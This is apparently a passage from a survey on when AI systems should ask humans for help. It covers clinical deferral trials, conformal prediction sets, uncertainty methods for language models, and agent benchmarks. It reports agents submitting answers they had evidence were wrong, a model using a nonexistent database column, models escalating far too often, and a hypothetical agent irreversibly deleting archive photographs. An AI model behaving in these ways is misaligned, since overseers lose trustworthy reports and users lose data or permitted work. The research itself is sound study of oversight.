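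| On conditions where the model was nearly always wrong | No AI | All predictions shown | Model defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Untreated when treatment was needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Treated when treatment was not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Deferring removed the unnecessary treatments that wrong predictions had caused, but clinicians still left more patients untreated than they did without AI. The accuracy difference (62% versus 55%) was not statistically significant, but the rise in untreated conditions was. Clinicians also rated the cases as slightly harder when the model deferred. The main results don't cover speed.

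Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed in writing that it did not mean this. Alternatively, the predictions still on the screen may have drawn attention to the other conditions. That could explain why deferral helped in the wildlife study, where each photograph had only one prediction to hide. A clinic could hide all the predictions for a patient until the doctor has recorded her own view, but the trial did not test this. The trial used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. A real trigger would leave some wrong predictions on the screen, so its results would probably be worse.

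### Showing people a list of answers

A system that asks for help could also show the reviewer its prediction set. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested this with 600 people on three tasks: naming objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, judging the emotion in online comments, and classifying names in sentences. Participants received either no help, the model's top three labels, or a conformal set that contained the true label about as often as the top three did.

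People were more accurate with conformal sets than with the top three labels or no help on every task. On the emotion task, they were right 59.1% of the time with conformal sets and 55.4% with the top three. Conformal sets had no consistent effect on speed. People classified names faster with them, but the group without help was the fastest on the emotion task.

These gains don't transfer directly to an ask trigger. The sets helped most when they contained a single label, and a conformal trigger would not send those cases to anyone. When Cresswell and colleagues enlarged the average set on the emotion task from 2.49 to 2.77 labels, people's accuracy fell to 56.9%. The model's top answer was right 67.2% of the time on that task, so people with help still did worse than the model alone.

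Much larger sets can stop helping. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024), 599 people each labeled 16 photographs, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. Twelve of the photographs had artificial blur, frost or snow. Average accuracy was 41% without help, 63% with the model's top label, 64% with its top ten and 66% with conformal sets. People took about 20 minutes on average, and slightly longer with the top ten or the conformal sets.

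| Hard photographs | Average set size | No help | Top label | Top ten | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted, smaller sets | 30 | 24% | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| Distorted, larger sets | 91 | 52% | 41% | 30% | 51% |

Sets of 30 labels nearly doubled people's accuracy, but people given sets of 91 did no better than people without help, although the sets contained the right label for nine of the ten photographs. On hard photographs without distortion, accuracy was 74% with sets of about 8 labels and 53% with sets of about 52. Differences between the photographs may explain part of that gap, since the model produces larger sets for images that are harder for it to classify. On easy distorted photographs, people did better with the top label (90%) than with a set (80%).

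Some designers make people choose from the set. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment by Straitouri and Rodriguez that compared this rule with a free choice among 16 labels. People restricted to the set tended to be more accurate when the model was well calibrated. But if the sets contain the correct label 90% of the time, people restricted to them can't be right more often than that, however skilled they are. A doctor limited to {benign, monitor} could not report a cancer she recognised. In medicine, the list should therefore include "none of these", much as the robots in KnowNo could choose an option that was not listed.

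### Checking the people and the threshold in use

These studies used simulations, written cases and online volunteers, so they can't replace figures from a working clinic or moderation team. The screening service should collect its own figures, first to check whether it asks for review too often. Growing waiting times and shorter reviews are early signs that it does. A more direct check is the model's error rate on the 100 least uncertain cases the service sends to reviewers each day. If that rate stays below 10.5% over several weeks, those reviews cost more than they save and the service should send fewer cases.

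Reviewers who approve the model's answers out of habit are harder to spot. At an r of 5, the model is right on 81% of the cases it sends, so a reviewer who always agrees is also right 81% of the time but corrects nothing. The service can mix in cases with known model errors and count how many each reviewer corrects. Out of 50 such cases, someone who corrects 90% of errors would miss about 5, so missing 15 is a clear warning. The results of Bondi and colleagues also support hiding the model's answer until the reviewer has entered one.

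The service can find out when sets are too large to help by leaving the list out of a random share of cases and recording reviewers' accuracy and time at each set size. Harder cases tend to have larger sets, so comparing cases with and without the list at the same set size separates the list's effect from the difficulty of the cases. Reviewers are better off without the list above the size where it stops improving their accuracy.

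A change in the inputs can make an old threshold unsuitable, as with the new camera in an earlier example, and a rule that always sends the top 800 cases can hide the change. Suppose a new type of scanner doubles the model's errors to 1,000 a day while r stays at 5. Reviewers still get 800 cases, but unreviewed errors rise from 348 to 697 a day. The service should therefore track how many cases would have exceeded last month's threshold, and use some of its reviews to audit a random sample of the cases the model keeps. Using 50 of the 800 reviews for this audit would reduce the number of errors reviewers see by at most about 8 a day at the original error rate.

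## Language models that answer or return several answers

A lesion classifier chooses from three labels, so engineers can compare several networks' probabilities label by label. A language model that answers in its own words has no fixed list, because it writes one token at a time and any sequence of tokens is a possible answer. Many sequences also mean the same thing. If a patient asks when to take a tablet, "before breakfast" and "in the morning, before eating" have separate probabilities, although the patient would do the same thing after reading either. A trigger that counts different wordings as disagreement therefore asks people about cases where there is nothing to decide. Using only the answers the model happened to write also leaves out all the others it might have given.

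### Grouping answers by meaning

The best-known method for a single model is semantic entropy, which dates from 2023. According to *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), the software samples several answers to the same question, groups the ones that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy across the groups. A second language model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. In the version that *HalluScan* (2026) uses, a group's probability is its share of the samples. If 16 samples fall into groups of 10, 4 and 2, the semantic entropy is 1.30 bits. Without grouping, the entropy would be 4 bits if all 16 answers were worded differently.

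All the samples come from one model, so the score is zero whenever that model repeats the same mistake. A small sample can also miss the model's uncertainty. If a model gives a different answer 5% of the time, 16 samples will all agree in 44% of cases. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) adds that small changes to a model can greatly change the probabilities of its answers, which is a reason to compare several versions of the model.

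### Five adapters on one model

Manchingal and colleagues build their Credal Large Language Models by training five different adapters for an unchanged base model. Each adapter takes about an hour to train on one graphics processor. The model gives a single answer if interval dominance, applied to the five adapters' probabilities, rules out all the others. Otherwise, it returns every answer that remains.

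In one of their examples, a passage about Diwali mentions special holiday meals, and the question is what families make for the festival. The probability that the answer's first token is "special" ranges from 0.029 to 0.938, because two of the adapters give a higher probability to "Special" with a capital letter. Four tokens survive interval dominance, so a system that used only the first token would ask a human about a difference in spelling.

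The method therefore also compares whole answers. It extends up to eight partial answers at once and drops one if its highest probability from any adapter is below the lower probability of the best finished answer. In the Diwali example, this produces five answers that differ in more than capitals, punctuation and articles. The method then uses each adapter to check whether pairs of answers mean the same thing, and it groups two answers only if all five adapters agree that they do. Here all five answers form one group, with a total probability between 0.776 and 0.872 depending on the adapter.

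The remaining 0.128 to 0.224 of the probability belongs to answers the search did not generate. Since those could mean anything, the method adds each adapter's unexplored probability to the upper probability of every group. It also requires the winning group's lower probability to be at least as large as the largest unexplored probability. Here 0.776 is well above 0.224, so the model gives its answer, which is correct.

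This caution lowers both the answer rate and the error rate. On CoQA, a collection of questions about short passages, the three base models gave a single answer to 40%, 48% and 31% of questions, and 5%, 4% and 9% of those answers were wrong. When Manchingal and colleagues ignored the unexplored probability, the models gave a single answer to 66%, 61% and 38% of questions, and 10%, 9% and 12% of those answers were wrong.

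Grouping the answers also introduces errors. In a development test, 38% of questions had a group that mixed answers marked right with answers marked wrong. The team read 40 of these and found that 31 were only marking errors, such as marking "Five" and "5" differently. Seven were real grouping errors, such as putting "a friend of his" with "a man named Stephens". If that sample is typical, about 7% of questions have a grouping error.

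### How often it commits, and how often it is right

The tests used three fairly small open models: Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. On two multiple-choice collections, where the first token is enough to identify the answer, the models committed to one answer on 73% to 91% of questions and were right on 89% to 98% of those. To check the probability ranges, the team sorted questions into bins by the midpoint of the chosen answer's range. Observed accuracy was inside the bin's average range in 24 of 30 bins.

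That count makes the method look better than it is, because the bins are very unequal in size. The most confident bin held 58% to 88% of the questions, and its accuracy fell below the range in four of the six combinations of model and collection. Those four bins contained about half of all the questions. The misses were only one or two percentage points, but all were in the direction of overconfidence. Most of the bins that passed had far wider ranges, which are easier to fall within.

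On CoQA the models committed to an answer on 31% to 48% of questions and were right on 91% to 96% of those. When the team replaced the passages with ones that didn't support the answer, the models committed on only 4% to 8%. This is the paper's most encouraging result for an ask trigger, since nobody had tuned a threshold to produce it. However, most of the remaining answers were wrong. The three models together answered 297 of 750 questions with the original passages and got about 17 wrong, but with the replaced passages they answered 37 and got 26 wrong. A sudden fall in the answer rate is therefore a reason for an operator to distrust the remaining answers too.

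The method can also ask too often. On TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions, the models committed to an answer on only 1% to 6% of questions when they had a passage to read, although their best answers were right on 76% to 86%. The adapters formatted their answers differently, which left nearly 80% of the probability unexplored. Without the passage, the models committed on 24% to 46% of questions and were right on at least 95% of those. Under a stricter rule, in which a wrong answer loses four times what a right one gains, the models answered 14% to 18% of CoQA questions and made no errors on those.

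### Comparison with averaging the adapters

The five adapters can also serve as an ordinary ensemble, with the entropy of their averaged first-token probabilities as the uncertainty score. The table shows each method's accuracy when it answers the 80% of questions it ranks as most certain. For semantic entropy, it gives the better of two versions.

| | Credal lower probability | Averaged ensemble | Semantic entropy |
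|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, CoQA | 85.0% | 84.5% | 78.0% |
| Gemma, TriviaQA with passage | 91.5% | 92.0% | 72.5% |
| Gemma, TriviaQA without | 84.5% | 83.5% | 75.5% |
| Llama, CoQA | 84.5% | 84.0% | 75.5% |
| Llama, TriviaQA with passage | 92.0% | 94.0% | 90.5% |
| Llama, TriviaQA without | 86.5% | 85.0% | 81.0% |
| Qwen, CoQA | 82.5% | 74.3% | 77.0% |
| Qwen, TriviaQA with passage | 86.0% | 90.5% | 79.0% |
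| Qwen, TriviaQA without | 62.0% | 66.0% | 62.0% |

The averaged ensemble is ahead in four of the nine rows. Each figure covers 200 answers, so a half-point gap is a single answer. The credal score has a large lead only for Qwen on CoQA. For Qwen, the averaged ensemble is also slightly ahead on one of the multiple-choice collections and better at detecting replaced passages.

The credal method's lead over semantic entropy is wider but harder to interpret, because semantic entropy used the base model without an adapter. On TriviaQA with passages, a Bayesian method with a single Gemma adapter reached 90.0%, so most of the credal method's 19-point lead over semantic entropy there probably comes from training on the task. The credal rule helps the ensemble mainly by making decisions without a tuned threshold, and less by improving the ranking.

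Either use of the ensemble needs five adapter passes for every token, which takes about 5.5 times the computation of the base model. For free text on CoQA, the credal method took 7 to 12 seconds per question to write the candidate answers and another 5 to 12 seconds to group them, compared with 2 to 3 seconds for semantic entropy. All five adapters share the same base model, so if that model learned a false fact before the adapters were added, all five may well repeat it with high confidence, much as the five networks did in Case 3.

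### Why harmful requests look certain

Manchingal and colleagues also gave the models 250 harmful requests and 250 ordinary instructions, and the models committed more often on the harmful ones.

| | Committed on harmful requests | Committed on ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 71.6% | 30.4% |
| Gemma | 97.2% | 38.4% |
| Qwen | 33.2% | 22.8% |

When the models gave a single answer to a harmful request, it was a refusal. Safety training makes refusals begin similarly, so all the adapters predict the same first token. A response to an ordinary instruction, such as a request for a short story, can begin well in many ways, and the adapters spread their probability over these openings.

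The uncertainty here is about what the model will write next, not whether the request is dangerous. A trigger that sends uncertain cases to a person would therefore miss most of the harmful requests in this test. Flagging confident answers instead wouldn't work either, because the models are just as confident on easy exam questions. A system that must bring in a person for dangerous requests needs a separate check for danger, just as an agent needs a separate rule for permission.

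### Probability on groups of tokens

*Random-Set Large Language Models* (Mubashar, Manchingal and Cuzzolin, 2025) applies random sets to language models, which then need one pass instead of five to give a range. For the next word of "Joe likes to play", such a model can put 0.5 each on "baseball" and "basketball" if Joe likes both equally, or put all its probability on the set containing both words if it has no evidence about which he likes.

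A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has too many possible groups, so the team used software to find 8,000 groups of similar tokens and enlarged the model's last layer to cover them. On multiple-choice science questions, this raised accuracy from 83.2% to 89.6% for Llama 2, from 91.6% to 93.0% for Mistral and from 87.6% to 91.8% for Phi-2.

The evidence for the ranges themselves is weaker. To test whether the ranges widen when a question makes no sense, the team paired CoQA passages with questions about other passages. The average width rose from 0.13 to 0.28, but the ordinary model's entropy also rose, from 0.39 to 0.90. Relative to the spread of the scores, the two measures distinguished mismatched questions from matched ones about equally well. On the multiple-choice questions, the average width rose only from 0.00 to 0.02, and entropy distinguished them somewhat better.

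The training target may explain the narrow ranges. It gives full belief to the correct token and to every group that contains it, which leaves no probability for the group beyond what the token already has. A model that fits its training data perfectly would therefore have ranges of zero width. Mubashar and colleagues compared their method only with the ordinary model, not with an ensemble or semantic entropy.

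### Consistent answers that are wrong

Some models give many wrong answers with no measurable uncertainty. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on general and medical questions. A large share of Qwen's answers had a semantic entropy of zero, including both right and wrong ones.

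No threshold can separate answers with the same score. Suppose 60% of a model's answers have zero entropy and one in ten of those is wrong. The operator can accept all of them, or a random subset, with an expected error rate of 10%, but can't use entropy to lower that rate. Phillips and colleagues found a limit like this with the Ministral model on biomedical questions. When the model answered more than a trivial share of the questions, the entropy-based methods could not bring its error rate down to 15%.

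The proposed remedy is a correctness probe, a small classifier trained on questions with known answers. It uses the model's internal activations for a question to predict whether the model will answer correctly. The table compares how well each score identified wrong answers on TriviaQA.

| AUROC | Semantic entropy | Correctness probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.884 | 0.813 |
| Qwen | 0.844 | 0.888 |
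| Gemma | 0.752 | 0.752 |
| Ministral | 0.823 | 0.750 |

Neither semantic entropy nor the probe is best for every model, and their rankings correlate only moderately, so each catches errors that the other misses. Combining them generally lowered the error rate at a given answer rate and brought that rate of error closer to the operator's target. The exception was a set of hard medical questions, where adding the probe to semantic entropy didn't reliably help the system hit its target. A clinic would most need the probe when the model is often wrong, but Phillips and colleagues suggest that it is harder to calibrate in those cases.

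### When a learned rule adds nothing

Some tasks for language models have fixed labels, and the model's top probability can then be a strong trigger for asking a human, without a set of answers. Li (2026), in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters to read reports of medical trials and classify whether a treatment increased an outcome, decreased it or made no significant difference. The model was wrong on 7.3% of 1,218 test questions. Among the 80% with the highest top probability, it was wrong on 2.6%. The other 20% contained 64 of the 89 errors, an error rate about ten times as high.

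Li also tested passing uncertain questions to a larger model, Gemma 4 31B, and trained a rule to choose which ones to pass. Deferring 10% of the questions gave a combined accuracy of 93.35%, whether they were chosen by the learned rule or by top probability. Li detected no difference between the two methods at any of the four deferral rates, and the data rule out a gain from the learned rule of more than about 0.4 percentage points.

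The learned rule had little room to improve accuracy, because the larger model was worse at this task, with 87.5% accuracy against the small model's 92.7%. The larger model was right on only 37 of the questions that the small model got wrong, and wrong on 100 that the small model got right. Deferring 20% or more of the questions by top probability made the combined system less accurate than the small model alone. The result is a good reason to try top probability before building anything more complicated. It is much weaker evidence about deferring to a person who can reread the whole trial report or write to its authors.

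In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*, Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026) send ambiguous texts to people. Their system uses five small additions to a language model to judge points such as whether a restaurant review praises the service. They treat disagreement among the five as epistemic uncertainty and use it to decide what data to collect. A separate output learns to predict where human annotators will disagree, and the system sends those texts, such as "The waiter was efficient, I suppose," to human review.

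For restaurant reviews, the correlation between that output and the share of annotators who answered "unknown" was 0.74 for one small model, compared with 0.35 for an ordinary ensemble without such training. But asking another person to read the sentence about the waiter only adds one more opinion. As with the lesion in Case 1, asking is most useful when the person has information beyond the text, and here that person is the diner.

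### Asking for a range through an API

Many organisations use a closed model through an API, which lets their software send text and get text back. They usually can't read the model's activations or change its layers. But they can ask it for a lower and an upper probability, which is the method of Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*. The prompt defines the lower probability as the smallest value the model considers plausible for an answer, and the upper probability as the largest it considers defensible. If the lower probabilities add up to more than 1, the software asks again. The overall score is

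uncertainty = 1 − sum of the lower probabilities

For the lesions, this would be 0 in Case 1 and 0.85 in Case 2, so it distinguishes an even split from a lack of knowledge.

In a controlled test, Yang and colleagues gave the model examples of a letter-shifting rule that turns APPLE into BQQMF, then had it apply the rule to a new word. They made some of the output letters lower case at random, which added uncertainty that learning could not remove. Ordinary uncertainty scores rose with this randomness, while the scores from the ranges stayed flat, as a measure of epistemic uncertainty should. The scores from the ranges also followed the fall in prediction error more closely as the model received more examples.

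The check on the sum only makes the numbers consistent, so a model can pass it while giving a wrong answer a lower probability of 0.95. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that expressions of doubt may reflect a learned communication style more than what the model knows. Expressing doubt in words is riskier than using numbers, since *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that models attach higher probabilities to phrases such as "unlikely" than people do, and that larger models don't reliably fix this.

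*Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a 2023 result in which asking GPT-4 for four candidate answers with probabilities improved its calibration on two question sets but worsened it on TriviaQA. A prompt that works for one kind of question therefore needs to be retested before a clinic uses it for another.

| Method | What it needs | Possible with text alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy from sample counts | Several answers to each question | Yes |
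| Stated lower and upper probabilities | A prompt, repeated if the sums fail | Yes |
| Range of probabilities stated by several models | Access to each model | Yes |
| Top probability | The model's token probabilities | No, but some APIs supply them |
| Credal adapters | Trained adapters and their token probabilities | No |
| Correctness probe | Internal activations and labelled answers | No |
| Random-set model | A new last layer and further training | No |

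*ShED-HD* (2025) likewise notes that the count-based form of semantic entropy works with black-box models. An organisation using any text-only method should set the threshold using its own questions with known answers. Medical-exam tests by Saketos and colleagues showed that agreement between samples is not enough by itself.

The results for credal adapters, random sets and correctness probes all come from models with 9 billion parameters or fewer, and mostly from short answers. Phillips and colleagues caution that larger frontier models may fail differently. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but its mistakes could be more consistent, which would leave less disagreement for a trigger to detect. An organisation that uses a 2026 frontier model has to test the trigger on its own questions, and again whenever the provider updates the model.

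## Agents that must decide mid-task whether to stop and ask

An agent carries out a task in many steps, such as searching a database, editing files or moving a robot arm, and each step affects the later ones. If every step of a 50-step task has a 98% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the whole task goes right only 36% of the time. Some steps, such as deleting a file or sending a payment, are also hard or impossible to undo. The missing information is often an instruction or a preference, which uncertainty about labels may not reflect.

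### Five versions with the same assumption

Suppose a clinic tells an agent to save storage space by removing duplicate photographs from its archive. Many patients have two photographs of the same lesion, taken a year apart. Five versions of the agent's model all treat these as duplicates and give the action "delete the older photograph" probabilities of 0.96, 0.97, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.98. But the clinic meant exact copies, and its doctors need the older photographs to see whether a lesion has changed.

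The range is only 0.02 wide, and its lower end, 0.96, is well above the threshold of 0.8 that applies when a wrong action loses four times what a right one gains. The agent therefore deletes the photograph, then does the same for every other pair in the archive. One assumption causes all of these errors, so they aren't independent.

Raising the penalty for irreversible actions helps a little. If a wrong deletion does 100 times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold for deleting rises to 0.99 and the agent asks. But it would then ask before almost every deletion, and it still wouldn't ask if all five versions gave a probability of 0.995. Having each version list what "duplicate" could mean before choosing an action may work better, because the conflict becomes visible as soon as one version lists "exact copies". Moving the files to a folder from which the clinic can restore them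 would make the mistake much less harmful.

Question-answering systems have the same problem. *PassiveQA* (Baidya, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks whether they qualify for redundancy pay. The system finds the correct rule, which requires two years of service, but answers yes without asking how long the user has worked there. The user has worked there for only fourteen months, so the answer is wrong. Baidya argues that a single confidence score can't distinguish missing information that the user could supply from information that nobody can supply, although the system should ask in the first case and abstain in the second.

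### Tasks with missing information

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents notice such gaps. In half of the benchmark's 300 tasks, the agent changes real software, and in the other half it answers a question by writing a database query. Annotators removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each task, creating gaps they call blockers. Of the 1,131 blockers, 42% are missing information, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictions. In one task, the agent must count "quick pit stops" but isn't told how short a quick stop is.

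The annotators rejected any blocker that an experienced developer could guess, and they kept the answers out of everything the agent could read. Most blockers become apparent only after the agent starts work. For example, a request for "overcrowded" schools seems clear until the agent opens the database and finds no definition of the word. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the blockers when it could explore the database, compared with 11% when it had only the task description.

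The agent asks questions through a tool that simulates a person. A second language model compares each question with the list of blockers. It returns the missing information if the question targets one of them, and otherwise replies "irrelevant question". The main score, Ask-F1, combines two rates:

precision = relevant questions / all questions

recall = blockers resolved / all blockers

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

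An agent that resolves four of five blockers by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80%. If only four of the questions were relevant, its precision is 8% and its Ask-F1 is 14.5%, so an agent doesn't score well by asking about everything.

In the table, an agent passes a task if at least one of three attempts succeeds. The last three columns cover both kinds of task.

| | Software tasks passed | Database tasks passed | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
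|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 32% | 27% | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15% | 39% | 36% | 50% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9% | 39% | 40% | 49% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5% | 35% | 39% | 48% | 43% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0% | 29% | 62% | 29% | 40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1% | 17% | 53% | 25% | 34% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 2% | 5% | 56% | 18% | 28% |

Trinh and colleagues tested four of these models with all the information supplied, and the models passed 86% to 91% of the database tasks and 67% to 85% of the software tasks. Much of the drop from these rates comes from compounding, because an agent has to resolve every blocker to pass a task. An agent that independently resolves each blocker with 53% probability would resolve all four in a typical task 8% of the time, and would do so in at least one of three attempts 22% of the time. GPT-5.5 passed 29% overall.

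These models date from early 2026, and current ones may do better. Recall doubled between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, but Ask-F1 fell slightly between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, so a newer version isn't always better at asking.

The models also failed in different ways. In one task, GPT-5.4 used a column measuring economic resilience even though, according to the documentation, the database had no such column. Claude Opus 4.6 more often submitted an answer despite having clear evidence that the answer was wrong, even when it could have asked. A better uncertainty estimate probably wouldn't fix the second failure, because the agent had already detected the problem and didn't act on it.

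Every task in the benchmark has something missing, so the results can't show how often an agent would interrupt a task that was complete. The simulated person also treats sensible questions about anything outside the list as irrelevant. But the benchmark does measure how often agents fail to stop when they should, which logs from deployed agents can't show. Anthropic's figures on why Claude stops during coding work, for example, cover only the stops it made.

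Trinh and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to ask better questions. The model received a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a blocker and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, it also received a reward equal to the share of blockers it had found. With four blockers, a useful new question is worth 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55, so asking raises the expected reward if the chance that the question is useful is above 0.1/0.65, or about 15%. An organisation whose staff have little time for questions would want a larger penalty.

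Training raised precision, recall and the share of tasks passed. A model trained only on database tasks also asked better questions on software tasks, and vice versa, though these gains were smaller. The tests used only 30 new tasks of each kind, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

### How sure a model has to be

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) measured how likely a prediction has to be right before a model acts on it. Eight models made predictions about hotel cancellations, loan approvals, toxic comments and film preferences. Each prompt gave the accuracy of a simple rule for cases of that kind, such as "91% of applications were approved". After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person.

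By Chow's rule, if an error is R times as bad as escalating, the model should act when its chance of being right is above 1 − 1/R. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. Setting 1 − 1/R equal to that accuracy and solving gives the value of R for which the model's threshold would be right.

| | Implied threshold | Matching cost ratio R |
|---|---|---|
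| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% | none |

A threshold above 100% means the fitted line predicts escalation more than half the time even at perfect accuracy. The thresholds are rough because some models' escalation rates didn't fall steadily as accuracy rose.

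Model size doesn't predict the threshold. The larger Qwen model is more cautious than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini is much less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano. A company that moved from nano to mini for better answers would also get an agent that acts on much weaker evidence. The models' confidence in their own accuracy doesn't predict the threshold either. They overestimated their accuracy in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition, and some of the overconfident models still escalated most of the time.

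One remedy is to tell the model how large the penalty for an error is. The next table shows how often two models made the right choice when the penalty for an error was four times the penalty for escalating, which means a model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 75%.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
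| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Fine-tuning worked even better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on written calculations that took the accuracy from the prompt, multiplied the error rate by R and compared the result with 1. The model then made the right choice in every test except one exact tie, even on film preferences, which were not in its training data. When the prompt left out the accuracy, the model made up a figure and was right about 84% of the time. The training thus taught it to apply a threshold to a known probability, which an agent in the middle of a task rarely has.

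### Stopping partway through

An agent that works in steps can also wait before asking, because the next step may show whether it is on the right track. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) treats this as an optimal-stopping problem, in which a decision-maker must choose when to stop gathering evidence. In the paper, a small model hands the task to a stronger model instead of to a person.

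Let b be the small model's estimated chance of finishing correctly and q the stronger model's chance. An error costs L, handing over costs h, and each of the n remaining steps costs c. The two options then have these expected costs:

hand over now: h + (1 − q) × L

finish alone: n × c + (1 − b) × L

Handing over is cheaper when

b < q − h/L + n × c/L

Shaikh simulated tasks of 40 steps with L = 1, h = 0.15, q = 0.90 and c = 0.002. The threshold was 0.83 at the first step and 0.75 at the last. The small model started with a 60% chance of success, so this rule handed over 62% of tasks at the first step.

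The rule leaves out a third option, taking one more step and then deciding again. Software can find the best policy by working backwards from the last step. One more step carries a penalty of only 0.002 and brings new evidence, so the best threshold stays between 0.02 and 0.08 until the last step, when it jumps to 0.75. This policy handed over 40% of tasks and got 96.0% right, while the simpler rule handed over 68% and got 93.4% right.

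Waiting is safe only if the extra steps do no harm. In Shaikh's model, the penalty for each step covers only computing time, which suits a system that is writing an answer. For the agent in the photograph archive, the next step might delete something, so the penalty would have to include the expected damage. A higher penalty can raise the early thresholds sharply. When Shaikh multiplied it by ten, they rose to about 1, which means handing over immediately.

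The simulation also included confident mistakes, where a failing task gives the same signals as a successful one. When these made up 30% of failing tasks, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The share of tasks handed over also fell, from 47% to 37%, although the small model needed just as much help.

Shaikh then tried a simpler version with one fixed threshold on 257 programming tasks. The small model solved 62.3% alone, the larger one solved 80.9% alone, and together they solved 74.7%. The small model handed over 37% of the tasks, on average 29% of the way through its answer. Together the two models generated slightly fewer tokens than the small one did alone, though each token from the larger model takes more compute. The test didn't include the step-by-step thresholds, so it isn't evidence that they do better outside the simulation.

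*Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule to abandon reasoning that looks unlikely to succeed. After every token, a small added network estimates the chance that the final answer will be correct, and the model stops when that estimate falls below the value of a fallback, which could be a human expert. Phi-3 was right on only 16% of olympiad mathematics problems. When it abandoned 90% of them, it was right on 64% of the rest, compared with 34% for the alternatives. But the rule can stop reasoning that would have recovered.

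Both methods reduce the agent's uncertainty to a single estimated chance of success. KnowNo instead keeps a set of possible actions, so the person answering can see the robot's options.

### Robots in unfamiliar situations

A vision-language-action policy is a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. An ensemble of two policies can estimate its epistemic uncertainty, but someone has to train and run the second one. In *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) tried a method that needs only one policy. It measures how far the current situation is from the training demonstrations, using the policy's internal representation of each. With a single demonstration, the score is

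score = 1 − k² / (1 + λ), where k = exp(−distance² / (2 × ℓ²))

The constant ℓ sets the scale of distance, and λ is a small number such as 0.001. The score is close to 0 at the demonstration, about 0.63 at a distance of ℓ, and close to 1 far away. With many demonstrations, the formula also accounts for how similar they are to one another. It produces a single score, as does the two-policy disagreement once the software has summarised it.

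Keller and colleagues tested two versions of the score on simulated household tasks, with a better-trained policy standing in for the human helper. They measured how well each score identified the situations to hand over, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is ideal. The one-policy scores reached 0.50 and 0.51, and the two-policy ensemble reached 0.48. The faster one-policy version took 0.8 minutes to score 500 starting situations, compared with 38.8 minutes for the ensemble.

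However, counting the training demonstrations for each task did just as well, at 0.52. The scores mostly reflected which tasks the policy had hardly trained on. When used to distinguish between situations within the same task, none of them did better than 0.11. This is partly due to chance, since the same policy often succeeded on one run and failed on the next from an identical start.

The scores did better within tasks, at 0.40 to 0.46, when the team changed the camera images or the wording of the instructions. This was a favourable test because the helper policy had trained on the same kinds of change.

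A situation can be unfamiliar even when no instruction is missing. Both one-policy scores flagged nearly every heavily reworded instruction, although its meaning was the same. The flags were still useful because the rewording often made the robot fail. But if someone asks for "the bowl" in a familiar kitchen with two familiar bowls, the score could easily be low even though the robot needs to ask which one.

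### Guarantees with a mentor

Theorists have proved that some idealised agents can stay safe by consulting a mentor. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that keeps a set of world models, each of which predicts the consequences of the agent's actions and the reward they will bring. The agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models, which is the maximin rule applied to whole courses of action. At any step it can instead defer to the mentor, who may be a person or a policy known to be safe.

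Suppose the set for the photograph archive contains three models. In two of them, deleting the older photographs earns a reward of 1. In the third, the doctors need those photographs, and deleting them earns −100. The worst case is −100 for deleting them and 0 for keeping them, so the agent keeps them.

Cohen shows that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with a probability as high as the designer chooses, never cause an unprecedented event. The designer doesn't have to specify which events would be bad. The agent also comes to perform at least as well as the mentor, while the chance that it defers falls to zero.

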